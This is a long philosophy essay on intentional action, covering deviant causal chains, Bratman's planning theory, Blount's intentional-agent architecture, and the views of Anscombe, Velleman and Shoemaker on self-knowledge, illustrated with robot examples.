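It isn't enough that an agent's beliefs and desires cause what it does, as Davidson himself showed in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he never chose to do it and didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

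Some causal chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the chain must roughly follow the agent's reasoning about how to bring the result about. The gunman had reasoned about a bullet, not about pigs, so on this proposal he didn't kill his victim intentionally. Davidson wasn't sure that the proposal dealt with every such case. It also helps little with the climber, whose chain goes wrong before his hand moves. People reasoning about how to do something don't usually include the steps by which their desires will move their muscles, so their reasoning has nothing to compare with that part of the chain.

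Adding another mental state does not help either. We could require that the climber's belief and desire first cause him to want to loosen his hold, and that this second want cause the loosening. But the second want might also cause it by unnerving him, just as the first did.

The robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its planner has the goal of getting rid of the cup and the information that opening the gripper would do it. Evaluating that option takes so much power that the supply dips and the gripper goes slack. Here, unlike with the short in the worn cable, the goal and the information caused the cup to fall, but the planner never chose to drop it.

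According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists now say that the right mental states must cause the movement in the right way, meaning non-deviantly. This labels the missing condition without explaining it. Davidson despaired of explaining it, and he withdrew a 1963 footnote in which he had looked forward to a full analysis. He kept the causal theory because he thought that acting could be a matter of causes even if nobody could define it in terms of them. Other critics object that an account of states causing movements leaves out the agent. The climber case is a problem even for people who accept such an account.

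### Staying in control of the movement

One repair to the causal theory requires the movement to be *sensitive* to what the agent intends, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. A climber who lets go of a rope on purpose controls how he does it. If he had decided to let the rope out slowly, his hand would have opened slowly. But if his hand trembles open, it would have opened the same way whatever he intended.

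Christopher Peacocke devised a case to show that sensitivity isn't enough. A neurophysiologist reads an intention from a patient's brain and then decides to stimulate her nerves so that her body makes exactly the movement she intended. The movement depends on her intention in every detail, but Peacocke held that it isn't her action. He proposed that the causal chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions. Aguilar points out in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* that this rules out too much. In a case John Bishop had described, an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional act, but the patient surely moves her own arm.

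Bishop's explanation of the difference was that most intentional actions are *sustained*. The agent keeps track of how a movement is going and adjusts it until it is complete. With the assistant, information about the arm's position travels back to the patient's brain, so she can regulate the movement. With the neurophysiologist, any such information goes to the neurophysiologist. In 1989 Bishop offered what he called the "Final Breakthrough", a set of conditions that he thought were together necessary and sufficient. Someone performs a basic action, such as raising an arm, intentionally if and only if:

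1. she has a basic intention to do it;
2. this intention causes behaviour of the right type;
3. the mechanism that connects them is sensitive to the intention;
4. if the mechanism uses feedback, the feedback returns to her own central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

Aguilar objects that if the neurophysiologist can carry signals from the patient's brain to her arm, the neurophysiologist can also carry feedback from her arm to her brain. All four conditions then hold, and Bishop has to count the movement as her action, although it did not seem to be one before.

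How much this shows depends on whether the movement still seems not to be hers. The more faithfully the neurophysiologist relays signals in both directions, the more he resembles the assistant holding the wires. But he has to read each intention and decide each time to carry it out, while the assistant needn't know what is passing through the wires. Whether or not this difference matters, feedback doesn't distinguish the two cases. If it does matter, Peacocke was right that another person's decision can stop a movement from being the agent's own action, and wrong only to rule out every causal chain that contains such a decision.

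Another of Aguilar's cases is less convincing. An experimenter uses mirrors and false images to give an agent visual feedback that doesn't come from her hand. In a real experiment of this type, published in 1963, T. I. Nielsen unobtrusively showed people someone else's hand moving exactly as theirs did, and they firmly believed it was their own. Aguilar imagines that an agent guided by such images happens to move as she intends. He says the match is an accident. But the case requires the movement to be sensitive to her intention, and if it really is, the match isn't wholly accidental. Bishop could also require that the feedback come from the movement itself. He would then have to say what it takes for information to come from its source in the right way, which raises the original difficulty again, this time about feedback.

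The climber fails the sensitivity condition, not the feedback condition. He can feel his hand opening, so the feedback reaches his brain as it should, but he can't do anything with it. Bishop added the feedback condition mainly to handle cases involving a second agent.

### What the mechanism is for

Berent Enç, who also treated agents as functional systems, argued roughly that an agent acts intentionally when its brain, nerves and muscles do their job of turning intentions into the movements intended. They aren't doing that job when horror brings on a tremor. Likewise, the robot's planner is connected to its gripper so that the gripper will open when the planner selects that action. If a dip in the power supply opens the gripper, the connection isn't doing its job.

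This handles the climber's case, provided that we pick the right function. His trembling might be a normal response to fear and might have a function of its own. So everything in the chain must have worked as it should, and the chain must also have worked as a means of carrying out what the agent intended.

An animal's parts could get their functions from evolution or learning, but the robot's parts get theirs from engineers. The heat reflex does its assigned job perfectly every time it ruins a plan, so doing that job isn't enough to make a movement intentional. The causal theory also needs a goal and a belief behind the movement, which the planned drop has and the reflex lacks. It still needs the mechanism to do its job, which rules out the power failure. Neither condition requires a part that classifies the robot's internal events. The assistant holding the wires is harder to account for,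 since neither evolution nor learning gave his hands the job of conducting a patient's intentions. Presumably they have that job because he has taken it on, in which case one agent's intentional action can depend on what another agent is trying to do.

### Could self-interpretation exclude the climber?

The self-interpretation account might do better. On that account, the climber didn't let go on purpose, because he didn't take the trembling in his hand to be his decision. This is the right answer if his self-interpreting layer works well.

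This classification can go wrong, however, and it easily would in the climber's case. He wanted to be rid of his companion, he knew how to do it, and at that moment his hand opened. The robot's monitor would find much the same pattern of evidence if a short occurred just as a release was due. The climber may be convinced afterwards that he let the man go, and may feel guilty for the rest of his life, but his conviction doesn't make the tremor a decision. A defender can reply, as with the short, that the layer must classify the event correctly. But that requires a fact about whether the event was a decision that moved his hand in the right way, and the account assumes that fact without explaining it.

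An accurate self-interpretation doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the climber decides to let go, but intends to shout a warning first. He correctly recognises the decision as his own, which horrifies him, and his hand opens before he has shouted. He had the intention and classed it correctly, and classing it helped to cause the kind of movement he intended. Even so, he didn't let go intentionally, because his self-interpretation was itself part of a deviant causal chain.

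The defender could add that the agent's recognition of its decision must guide the movement continuously, so that the hand opens in the way and at the time decided on. This would exclude the case, but only because it requires guidance, which Bishop's conditions already required without requiring the agent to classify anything. So deviant chains give us no reason to prefer the self-interpretation account to the causal theory. They also give us no reason to reject the self-interpretation account, since any account on which something in the agent must cause the movement has to explain the right way for it to do so.

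### Intentions as plans

In 1963 Davidson thought that intentions didn't exist apart from an agent's reasons. To say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother was only to describe his churchgoing in terms of what he wanted and believed. This account works badly for someone who intends to build a squirrel house but hasn't started and may never start, because there is no action to describe. When Davidson took up such cases in the 1970s, he came to regard intending as the basic notion and the hardest to explain.

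Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes people as planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they will do and then organise other things around it. Sometimes they settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive. For example, a cook who finds two soups equally appealing has to pick one before she can go shopping. After she picks, her desires still favour neither soup, but she buys leeks rather than lentils. On Bratman's view, her intention explains why she buys leeks, and it is a separate state from her beliefs and desires.

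Someone who wants to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires can reply that a person who decides to make leek soup gains the new belief that she will make it. Bratman doubted that intending always brings such a belief. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He wouldn't believe that he was going to stop, but he would still plan to. He presented his case against the reduction as an indirect one, resting on how well a theory works when it treats intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires.

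Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both. He holds that a person's intentions should be *strongly consistent*, meaning that it should be possible to carry them all out together in a world where the person's beliefs are true. Plans that can't all succeed are no use for coordinating one's activities.

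The same demand lets an intention filter later planning. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* gives the example of deciding to walk to a bakery, which makes it easier to plan a stop at the shop next door and rules out buying more than one can carry home. One can also plan on sandwiches for tomorrow before setting out.

To do any of this, an intention has to last. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argued that it is rational for people with limited time and attention to resist reopening questions they have settled. He stressed that they often do this out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. This is a difficulty for the view that intentional action depends on self-interpretation. A woman who plans to walk to the bakery can stick to her plan without ever thinking about it as a plan or asking whether it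 is still hers. Just having the plan can keep her from considering other options.

Not everyone accepts that an intention is a state. According to *Disjunctivism about Intending*, acting with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or making some kind of failed attempt to do it intentionally, and the two have no inner state in common. If that is correct, it is a mistake to look for the component in which an agent keeps its intentions, or to design a monitor to detect them. But most philosophers follow Bratman in treating intentions as states. The example of the cook's leeks makes this view tempting, because her decision seems to have an effect before she has succeeded or failed at anything.

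### Two video games

Bratman used three versions of a video game to argue against what he called the Simple View, the natural idea that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally.

In the first version, the player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. In the second version, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. Again he hits target 1 intentionally. If he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying just as hard, and with the same skill, to hit both.

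In the third version, he knows that the games are linked. Hitting either target earns a reward, but nobody can hit both, and if both are about to be hit, the machines shut down. It can still make sense to play both. Suppose each shot has an independent 30% chance of being on course. Playing one game gives a 30% chance of the reward. Playing both gives a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), with a 9% chance of a shutdown. He plays both and hits target 1.

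He hit target 1 intentionally, just as before. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it, and since the two attempts were alike, he must also have intended to hit target 2. He knew that he couldn't do both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational. But what he did wasn't irrational. Therefore he didn't intend to hit either target in particular, and the Simple View is false.

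A defender of the Simple View might say that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman answered that this would be right if the player had fired a single shot at both targets, or couldn't tell which one was in front of him. But in Bratman's case, the sight of target 1 guided the hand aimed at it, and the player stopped trying when he saw that he had hit it. A defender might also reply that the demand for consistency applies only to intentions for the future, but a plan made in the morning to play the games is still part of the day's plans when the time comes to play them.

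Bratman's argument needs only that a person can try to do something without intending to do it, and the linked games show this. That holds even if the ease with which people try for conflicting goals makes the second reply harder to dismiss than he thought. He concluded that a person who does something intentionally must intend *something*, such as to try for each target, but not necessarily the thing he does. Bratman called the range of things that an intention can lead someone to do intentionally its "motivational potential", which is wider than what the person intends.

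The self-interpretation account can't require that agents take themselves to have decided on precisely what they do intentionally. If it did, the player would have to class the event that led to his successful shot as a decision to hit target 1. He would then also have to ascribe to himself a decision to hit target 2, and so credit himself with plans he knew he couldn't carry out together. It would be more accurate for him to describe himself as trying to hit each target.

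### The control loop

Computer scientists took up Bratman's ideas in the late 1980s and built them into programs with separate records for beliefs, desires and intentions. In an influential 1990 paper, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described intention as "choice with commitment". Blount (2013), in *An Architecture for Intentional Agents*, took from it the idea that an agent commits persistently both to a goal and to some activity meant to achieve it. Designs in this tradition vary. Blount's broadly resembles them, though Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (2018) that nobody had worked out the exact relation. His design is useful here because he wrote out every rule.

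The program first observes the world and starts a record. Then it repeats four steps:

1. It interprets what it has observed. If something is unexpected, it works out which outside events it must have missed.
2. It finds an action that it intends to perform now.
3. It attempts the action and records the attempt.
4. It observes the world again, including whether the attempt worked and whether it has reached its goal. It adds this to the record and returns to step 1.

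In Blount's example, an agent called Bob is in the first of four rooms in a row, and his boss asks him to meet John, who is in the third. Bob's beliefs are his model of the rooms and his record of what has happened. His desire is the goal of meeting John, which comes from outside, through his boss's request. His intention is an "activity", which consists of that goal and a plan to walk through two doorways.

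Blount represents Bob's commitment to activity *m* by status(*m*, *k*). The number *k* is −1 if Bob isn't committed to the activity, 0 once he has started it, and after that the number of the last step he has completed. The central rule, slightly simplified, is:

*a* causes status(*m*, *k* + 1) if status(*m*, *k*) and next_action(*m*, *a*)

When Bob performs the next action of an activity, his record of its status advances by one step. If nothing unexpected happens, the status goes from −1 to 0 when he starts, to 1 when he reaches the second room, and to 2 when he reaches the third. Bob has now met John, so the goal is no longer active. He then performs a mental action of stopping, which returns the status to −1.

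In step 2 the program decides what to do by looking at its own commitments:

| Goal | Activity | What Bob intends to do now |
|---|---|---|
| None active | None active | Wait |
| No longer active | Still active | Stop the activity |
| Active | Active | Take the next step if the plan could still succeed, otherwise stop |
| Active | None active | Start the activity that needs the fewest physical actions, or wait if none would work |

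If John comes to meet him in the second room, Bob stops there instead of walking on to the third. If he sees John leave for the fourth room, he drops the old plan and makes a new one that ends there. He is also optimistic, so when he learns that John has left the third room and could be in either the second or the fourth, he continues because the plan still has a chance of working. He also has to act without delay. If he had the goal and a workable plan but merely waited, he would break no law of his world, but Blount wouldn't count his history as that of an intentional agent.

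The loop makes much of what Bratman described precise. It stores a decision, keeps to it, and drops it for specified reasons. It does much less to address Bishop's concerns, because the program represents moving to the next room as a single symbol, which either takes effect or doesn't. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* describes Elisabeth Pacherie's model, which has three levels of intention. For example, someone forms a distal intention to pick up a pen from her desk, a proximal intention to pick up a particular pen, and a motor intention that specifies the movement for grasping it. If the grasp fails, she can change the movement, the pen or the plan. Blount's Bob has something like the distal level and leaves the proximal and motor levels to whatever system moves him. A kitchen robot would need both a planner like Bob's and controllers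 that guide its arm as it moves.

### Is the program interpreting itself?

The program has to represent its own commitments at several points. In step 2, it needs a record of which goal is active and how far it has got in order to choose between continuing, stopping and starting. In step 4, it has to identify which goal to check. Step 3 requires only the action itself, but the program also records that it made an attempt, so that in the next round it can compare what it tried to do with what happened. If Bob tries to enter the fourth room and fails, he concludes from this comparison that John has locked the door.

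The program falls short of self-interpretation because it can't be wrong about its own commitments. The possibility of error was one of the three conditions that separated interpretation from mere feedback in the case of the gripper. The program meets the other two, since its status record sorts activities into those not begun, under way and completed, and it uses the result to decide what to do.

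When Bob arrives and finds John gone, he can't tell whether John left while Bob was starting his activity, during Bob's first move, or during his second, so he has to consider several possible pasts. Blount proved, as a first lemma, that these pasts may differ about the physical world but always agree on which goals Bob had and how far he had got with his plans. They agree because the status entry is itself the commitment, much as writing a name in a surgery's appointment book gives a patient the appointment. The entry doesn't report a commitment that exists somewhere else, so the agreement doesn't depend on Bob being good at examining himself.

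Blount also assumes that an agent's action occurs only if the agent attempted it. If we gave the kitchen robot this program and listed opening the gripper among its actions, it couldn't consider the possibility that the gripper had opened without its trying. A designer could avoid this problem by listing "the cable shorts" as an outside event. The robot could then diagnose the short the way Bob diagnoses a locked door, even though the cable is inside the robot's casing.

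Inclezan and colleagues' adaptation of Blount's rules gives a further sign of how little Bob's program represents about itself. They adapted the rules to answer questions about stories set in restaurants. In one, a customer called Nicole orders lentil soup, the waitress tells her that it is on the house, and a reader should work out that Nicole didn't pay. They had to keep track of a customer, a waiter and a cook, so they added a term to each commitment to show whose it was. Bob's program had no such term because every commitment in it was Bob's. He represents that there is a plan and that it has reached step 1, but his record doesn't distinguish his own plans from anyone else's.

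A person can be wrong about her own intentions and actions in ways that Bob can't, even though she doesn't normally work out from evidence what she intends to do. If she says that she intends to go to the bakery, we don't ask how she knows. But she may forget her plan halfway down the street, whereas Blount assumes that his agent remembers every observation and every attempt. She may be mistaken about why she is going, like the man who poisons Charles. And if her leg jerks, she can wonder whether she moved it. A critic might therefore hold the program's reliability against it without disqualifying people too, because a person has something to interpret about herself, while Bob only has to look up what he intended and did.

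The difference wouldn't be hard to remove. Bob already has machinery for explaining unexpected observations, and a programmer could let it consider faults in his memory and movements he never attempted as possible explanations, alongside John's movements and the door. His record of his commitments would then be evidence he could doubt. This fits McCarthy's view that a system can use the same equipment for knowing about itself as for knowing about the world. The dispute about the causal theory is then about two versions of Bob that would both walk to the third room because they had the goal of meeting John and a plan for doing so. A defender of the self-interpretation account has to explain why only the second version would be walking there on purpose, even when nothing inside him went wrong.

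## Must an agent know what it is doing, and is that knowledge an interpretation of itself?

Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a person who walks somewhere on purpose knows that she is walking there and why. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the agent's reason and not merely for a cause. The question still applies if the answer is "no particular reason", but not if the agent can truthfully say "I wasn't aware I was doing that."

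This seems to support the self-interpretation account, since it makes an agent's understanding of what it is doing part of acting intentionally. But Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and an agent that interprets its own internal events seems to be observing itself.

### Knowledge without observation

Someone crossing a road may notice that she has set off the traffic lights. She knows this only because she saw the lights change, and for Anscombe that is another reason the question "Why?" doesn't apply. But she knows that she is crossing the road without having to observe it. According to Pacherie, in *Conscious Intentions*, Anscombe thought this practical knowledge was special because it doesn't rest on observation and because it is knowledge of what one is actually doing, not just of what one is trying to do.

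Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who takes a shopping list to town while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list. Anscombe called it "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she borrowed from Aquinas.

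The kitchen robot's monitor is like the detective, because its classification has to fit a signal that has already occurred. If a robot learned of all its movements this way, it would know about them as the pedestrian knows about the traffic lights. By Anscombe's test, it would never act intentionally, however accurately it interpreted itself.

A defender of the self-interpretation account can reply that a process inside an agent may use evidence without the agent observing anything. Anscombe herself said that people usually know the position of their limbs without observation, although nerves must carry the information to the brain. This answers part of the objection, but knowing where one's leg is still depends on matching where the leg already is. To count as practical knowledge, the robot's interpretation would have to come before the movement and help cause it. Even the gate on the gripper's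 wire doesn't quite meet this condition, because the monitor still classifies a signal that the planner has already sent.

David Velleman, following Kevin Falvey, uses the reliability of intentions to explain how someone can know about a movement in the world without observing it. If a person's intention to raise her arm reliably causes her arm to go up, then having the intention normally lets her know that she is raising it. She can still be wrong, as Pacherie notes. But if the connection is unreliable, she doesn't know that she is doing what she intends, and if her arm goes up anyway, she hasn't raised it intentionally.

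### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson thought people could do things intentionally without knowing they were doing them. He described a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doubts that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson said, he is making ten copies intentionally, though he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is.

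Michael Thompson has defended Anscombe by looking at how people usually make copies. Someone who needs ten will check the bottom sheet and write it out again if it is blank, so he is making ten copies the whole time, and knows it, even if the first attempt fails. If he has only one attempt and can't check, Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and nobody wins a lottery intentionally. The first half of this reply is convincing, but the lottery comparison isn't, because people win lotteries by chance alone. The man gets his tenth copy because he pressed hard, just as Bratman's video-game player hits the target through skill.

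Kieran Setiya weakens the requirement instead. On his view, someone who acts intentionally must believe he is doing at least one of the things he is intentionally doing, even if he has doubts about the rest. The copier has no doubt that he is writing and pressing hard, and he knows why he is pressing hard. Hadisi, in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, holds that how intentional an action is depends on the agent's degree of practical knowledge. The copier would then make the top copy more intentionally than the bottom one, which is odd, since he wants all ten equally and makes them with the same stroke.

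Setiya's version deals with the case using the fewest assumptions. It requires the robot to know that it is opening its gripper to get rid of a cup, but not that the cup is falling. It doesn't specify how the robot knows what it is doing.

### The agent who disappears

Velleman came to the topic of self-knowledge through an objection to the causal theory of action. In the standard version of that theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Velleman objected in a 1992 paper that the person does nothing in this story and is only the place where these events happen. This objection differs from the problem of deviant causal chains because it applies even when every cause works normally.

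Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. On reflection, he realises that weeks of grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused the behaviour that carried it out. Yet he may well feel that the resolution produced his words without his involvement and that he never decided anything.

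A defender of the self-interpretation account can cite this case in support, because what seems to be missing is his recognition, at the time, of what he was doing. But a defender of the causal theory could say that he ended the friendship on purpose and failed to notice, as people sometimes do. The case is more persuasive as evidence that there are two grades of action than as evidence that the lower grade isn't intentional.

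Harry Frankfurt had already tried to restore the agent's role in the account of action by adding desires about desires. On his proposal, someone acts autonomously when he wants to be moved by the desire that does move him. Alexander Seifert (2011), in an essay on Velleman's book *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, recounts Velleman's objection that a person can be as detached from these higher-order desires as from the lower-order ones.

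Jennifer Hornsby thinks we shouldn't look for the agent among mental events. In *Agency and Alienation* she argues that we should reject the standard causal story of action, at least as philosophers usually understand it, and recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. If Hornsby is right, a designer could list every part of a robot's mind without finding one that makes it an agent. Velleman kept the causal story and looked for something in the mind that could play the agent's role.

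### Doing what makes sense

Velleman presented his answer partly through a thought experiment about designing creatures. It appears in the introduction to his book, and Seifert quotes one of its results: "Your creatures should also share our sense of having an open future". In a 2007 paper that Pacherie discusses, Velleman needed only two ingredients, which are curiosity about what goes on in one's surroundings and the self-awareness to realise that one's own behaviour is part of what goes on there. A creature with both will want to understand what it does, and Velleman thought that it would thereby acquire a capacity for intentions without anyone having to build that capacity in separately.

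Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains how such an agent works:

1. The agent has a standing aim of knowing what it is doing.
2. It achieves this by not doing anything until it knows that it is going to do it.
3. It is inclined to do what it expects itself to do, so its expectation tends to make itself true. An intention is an expectation of this kind.
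4. The knowledge it wants includes an explanation. It therefore favours actions that would make sense in light of its motives and circumstances, and the considerations that would make an action intelligible in this way are its reasons for acting.

Suppose an agent sees that a glass is about to fall off a table and thinks, "I want to save the glass. I could save it by extending my hand. So I will extend my hand." Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, points out that the standard reading takes "I want to save the glass" to express the desire itself, while Velleman takes it to express the agent's awareness of the desire. For Velleman, the last sentence is an expectation, which the agent accepts because the first two would explain the movement. On this view, the agent's hand is then moved both by his desire to save the glass and by his desire to do what he now understands himself to be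 doing.

In Velleman's view, reasons against an action instead make it harder to understand. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offered the example of buying shoes he doesn't need. That description is accurate but makes it harder to see why he is buying them, so Velleman counts it as a reason to stop.

An agent needs to know what it is looking for, and the aim of self-understanding gives it something definite. Velleman argues in the article *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) that if a designer instead gave the agent a more obvious aim, such as doing whatever is rational, that would be like sending someone to hunt for something described only as "the quarry".

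Velleman's theory also explains how an agent could know what it will do without relying on evidence about itself. If the agent would extend its hand or keep it still depending on which it expected to do, either expectation would be correct, so the evidence doesn't force it to adopt one rather than the other. Velleman called this "epistemic freedom" and used it to explain why the future seems open to someone deciding what to do, even if that future is causally determined.

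### The robot that announced its plans

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, develops the idea with a robot he took from Dennett. The robot rolls around emitting the life story of a character called Gilbert. When somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes Gilbert being hit, and when somebody locks it in a closet, it calls for help. Dennett used the robot to argue that a self is a useful fiction, which a brain can produce without containing a self.

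Velleman noticed that in this example the robot's story always comes after the events it describes. A robot clever enough to send a thank-you note for its release should also be clever enough to announce "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door." It should then go in, because otherwise people will look for it in the wrong place. If it goes in partly because it said it would, its description of itself has helped to control its behaviour. Velleman concluded that the robot has a real central controller after all, which is the story itself. He thought that people do the same when they say "I'm going home" at the end of the day to get themselves out of the office.

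Velleman also cited an experiment by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1987), who asked people whether they expected to vote. Far more said yes than the usual turnout would suggest, but those who said yes also voted at a higher rate than average. He took this to show that people make their lives fit the stories they tell about themselves. The question may instead have reminded them of the election, or made them feel they had promised to vote. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2003 and found no clear effect on turnout. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are generally inclined to do what they expect of themselves, and the closet robot shows only that a machine could have such an inclination.

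### How much Velleman gives the self-interpretation account

Velleman agrees with the strong version of the self-interpretation account that an agent's understanding of itself must help to produce what it does. This understanding has to include representing its motives as its own. Someone who only explained his movements afterwards would not be acting in Velleman's full sense.

Velleman disagrees about what the agent interprets. The kitchen robot's monitor interprets an earlier signal, while Velleman's agent asks what it could do next that would make sense. Its answer is its decision, so it has no earlier decision to detect and label. This account fits Anscombe's shopping list much better than the monitor does. If the agent expects to extend its hand and the hand stays still, the error is in the execution, and the agent will usually try again.

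The agent still has to know that it wants to save the glass. It already has this desire, but Velleman's quarrel with his friend shows that people can have a desire without knowing it. So self-interpretation in the monitor's sense may happen earlier than the defender expected, when the agent finds out what it wants rather than when it identifies what moved its hand.

Velleman also doesn't claim that every intentional action meets his conditions. Alfred Mele criticised him for concentrating on "full-blooded" action, and Velleman accepted the criticism. He thinks that the word "action" applies to whatever is close enough to certain paradigm cases, and that how close it must be depends on the context. He also allows that people can act on a motive without acting for a reason. His theory describes the most reflective kind of action and doesn't try to explain cases like chewing gum, so someone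 who wants to show that dogs and simple robots never act intentionally can't rely on it.

### Hussain's objection

Hussain accepted much of this picture but doubted that it could account for reasons. Acting for a reason ordinarily means responding to something that *justifies* the action, but Velleman's agent responds to something that would *explain* it, which seems to be a different property. For example, a woman who knows that she always puts off her tax return would find it intelligible to put it off again and surprising to do it today, but her record of delay doesn't seem to be a reason to delay.

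Hussain argued that an agent could be aware that a consideration would explain an action and still sensibly ask whether that consideration was a reason to act. If that question is open, being aware of the explanation isn't the same as being aware of the reason.

Velleman replied that anyone deciding what to do must already care about making sense of his own behaviour. A person who stops trying to make sense of it has stopped deciding and has lost control of himself as an agent. Nor can he set that concern aside to ask whether he should have it, because asking is already an attempt to work out what to do. Velleman added that many of the reasons people give don't cite a goal. Someone whistles because he is happy, or refuses wine because he doesn't drink. People accept these answers as reasons, and the answers make the behaviour intelligible.

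The reply shows that an agent can't escape the aim, but an aim could be inescapable without being a source of good reasons. Velleman admitted this and made two concessions. He had said that the aim might belong to a system inside the agent, as the tendency to sneeze at cat hair does, rather than to the agent himself. He withdrew this because behaviour guided by the aim is supposed to be the agent's own doing. He also gave up trying to reduce the norms that govern belief to natural facts about belief. He now suggested, borrowing an idea from Nishi Shah, that people adopt norms that endorse and tidy up what their minds already do. An agent already inclined to do what makes sense comes to accept doing so as a standard, which makes its behaviour still easier for it to understand.

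This revision requires the agent to interpret itself even more, since it now understands itself as following a standard. But the revision doesn't obviously help with the tax return. The woman could adopt a standard of promptness and then find writing the return more intelligible, but Velleman still has to explain why she should adopt that standard rather than one that suits her habits.

Hussain's other example concerns two computers playing chess. One is built to break the rules occasionally, whenever the other is too busy backing up its memory to notice. We would naturally say that it cheats, but if its mechanisms determine which game it is playing, we could also say that it is playing a different game and breaking no rules. People choose between these descriptions by asking what the designer wanted. Hussain observed that Velleman's theory also relies on what the agent's mechanisms are *for*,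 although it was meant to show how agency could exist in a world of ordinary causes. Berent Enç's answer to the climber case relied on functions too. A designer will find this less troubling than Hussain did, since a designer can say what each part is for, but the function then comes from outside the agent.

### Could a rational agent be blind to its own beliefs?

The agent has to know that it wants to save the glass. In papers from the 1980s and 1990s, Sydney Shoemaker argued that, at least for beliefs, an agent does not get this kind of self-knowledge by looking inward.

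If people learned of their beliefs through a kind of inner sense, the beliefs would exist whether or not anyone was aware of them, just as cups exist whether or not anyone sees them. It should then be possible to lack the inner sense while everything else worked. Shoemaker called such a person "self-blind". George, a self-blind man, is rational and intelligent and has the concept of belief, but he can work out what he believes only by studying his own behaviour, as he would for someone else.

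Shoemaker then asked how George would act. George believes that it is raining. Being rational, he won't assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a sentence G. E. Moore made famous. He can see that nobody could sensibly assert it, even though it could be true. If asked whether he believes that it is raining, he will see that he should answer yes whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" He will also tell people what he believes when he wants their help, so that they can take it into account. He therefore behaves like someone who knows his own mind, without having to study himself. Shoemaker concluded that there is no reason to deny that he does know it, so a rational agent can't be self-blind about its beliefs. On this view, believing that one believes something comes with having the belief and being rational enough, and is not a separate state that an inner observer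 produces.

This argument partly supports the self-interpretation account and partly weakens it. If Shoemaker is right, any rational agent with the concept of belief will know what it believes, so self-knowledge isn't an optional extra like the robot's monitor. But the agent doesn't get this knowledge from an internal scanner or by classifying an event that it could have classified differently. Among the machines discussed so far, Blount's Bob comes closest to this, because his record of a commitment is the commitment itself. Bob lacks George's concepts, though, and can't say anything about himself.

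One can object that George only seems to know his beliefs. He may have learned to replace every question about what he believes with a question about the world. Shoemaker relied on the fact that nothing George did would reveal a lack of self-knowledge, but someone taking the designer's view could examine his internal workings. She might find a simple rule for answering questions and no record of George's beliefs as his own. It is hard to say whether that would show that George lacks self-knowledge or just show how people have it.

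The argument also covers less than the self-interpretation account needs. A person can tell whether she believes it's raining by thinking about the weather, but she won't always discover that she resents a friend by thinking about him. Thinking about whether the cup ought to go in the bin also won't tell the robot whether a short circuit opened its gripper. An agent may know its beliefs, and perhaps its decisions, without looking inward, and still need evidence to know which of its movements those decisions caused.

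### What intentions are for

Pacherie approaches self-knowledge by asking how intentions benefit the creatures that have them. On Bratman's planning theory, they let people deliberate ahead of time and coordinate what they do. Velleman objected that many intentions serve neither purpose. Someone who spontaneously scratches her ear hasn't planned anything, and a voter gains nothing by settling on a candidate before she reaches the booth. Velleman took from Anscombe's work the idea that such intentions might still provide self-knowledge, but he ultimately preferred to see the will as an accidental by-product of curiosity and self-awareness.

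Pacherie replies that curiosity and self-awareness must themselves be useful, and that knowledge helps a creature survive only if it affects behaviour. She thinks Bratman and Velleman both overlooked a more basic function of intentions, which is to monitor and control an action while it is under way. Someone going to see a colleague may try the wrong door, or pull a door that they should push. Their intention will reliably get them into the office only if they can notice and correct such errors. Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations depend on the same ability, since expecting to enter the office isn't enough to get someone inside.

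Much of this control is automatic. According to a widely used theory of movement, the brain computes the commands needed to reach a desired state and uses a copy of them to predict the result. It then compares the desired, predicted and actual states and corrects any mismatch. Umberto Castiello and colleagues (1991) asked people to grasp a target that sometimes moved after they began reaching, and to shout when they noticed it move. The participants' hands began to correct course more than 300 milliseconds before they shouted.

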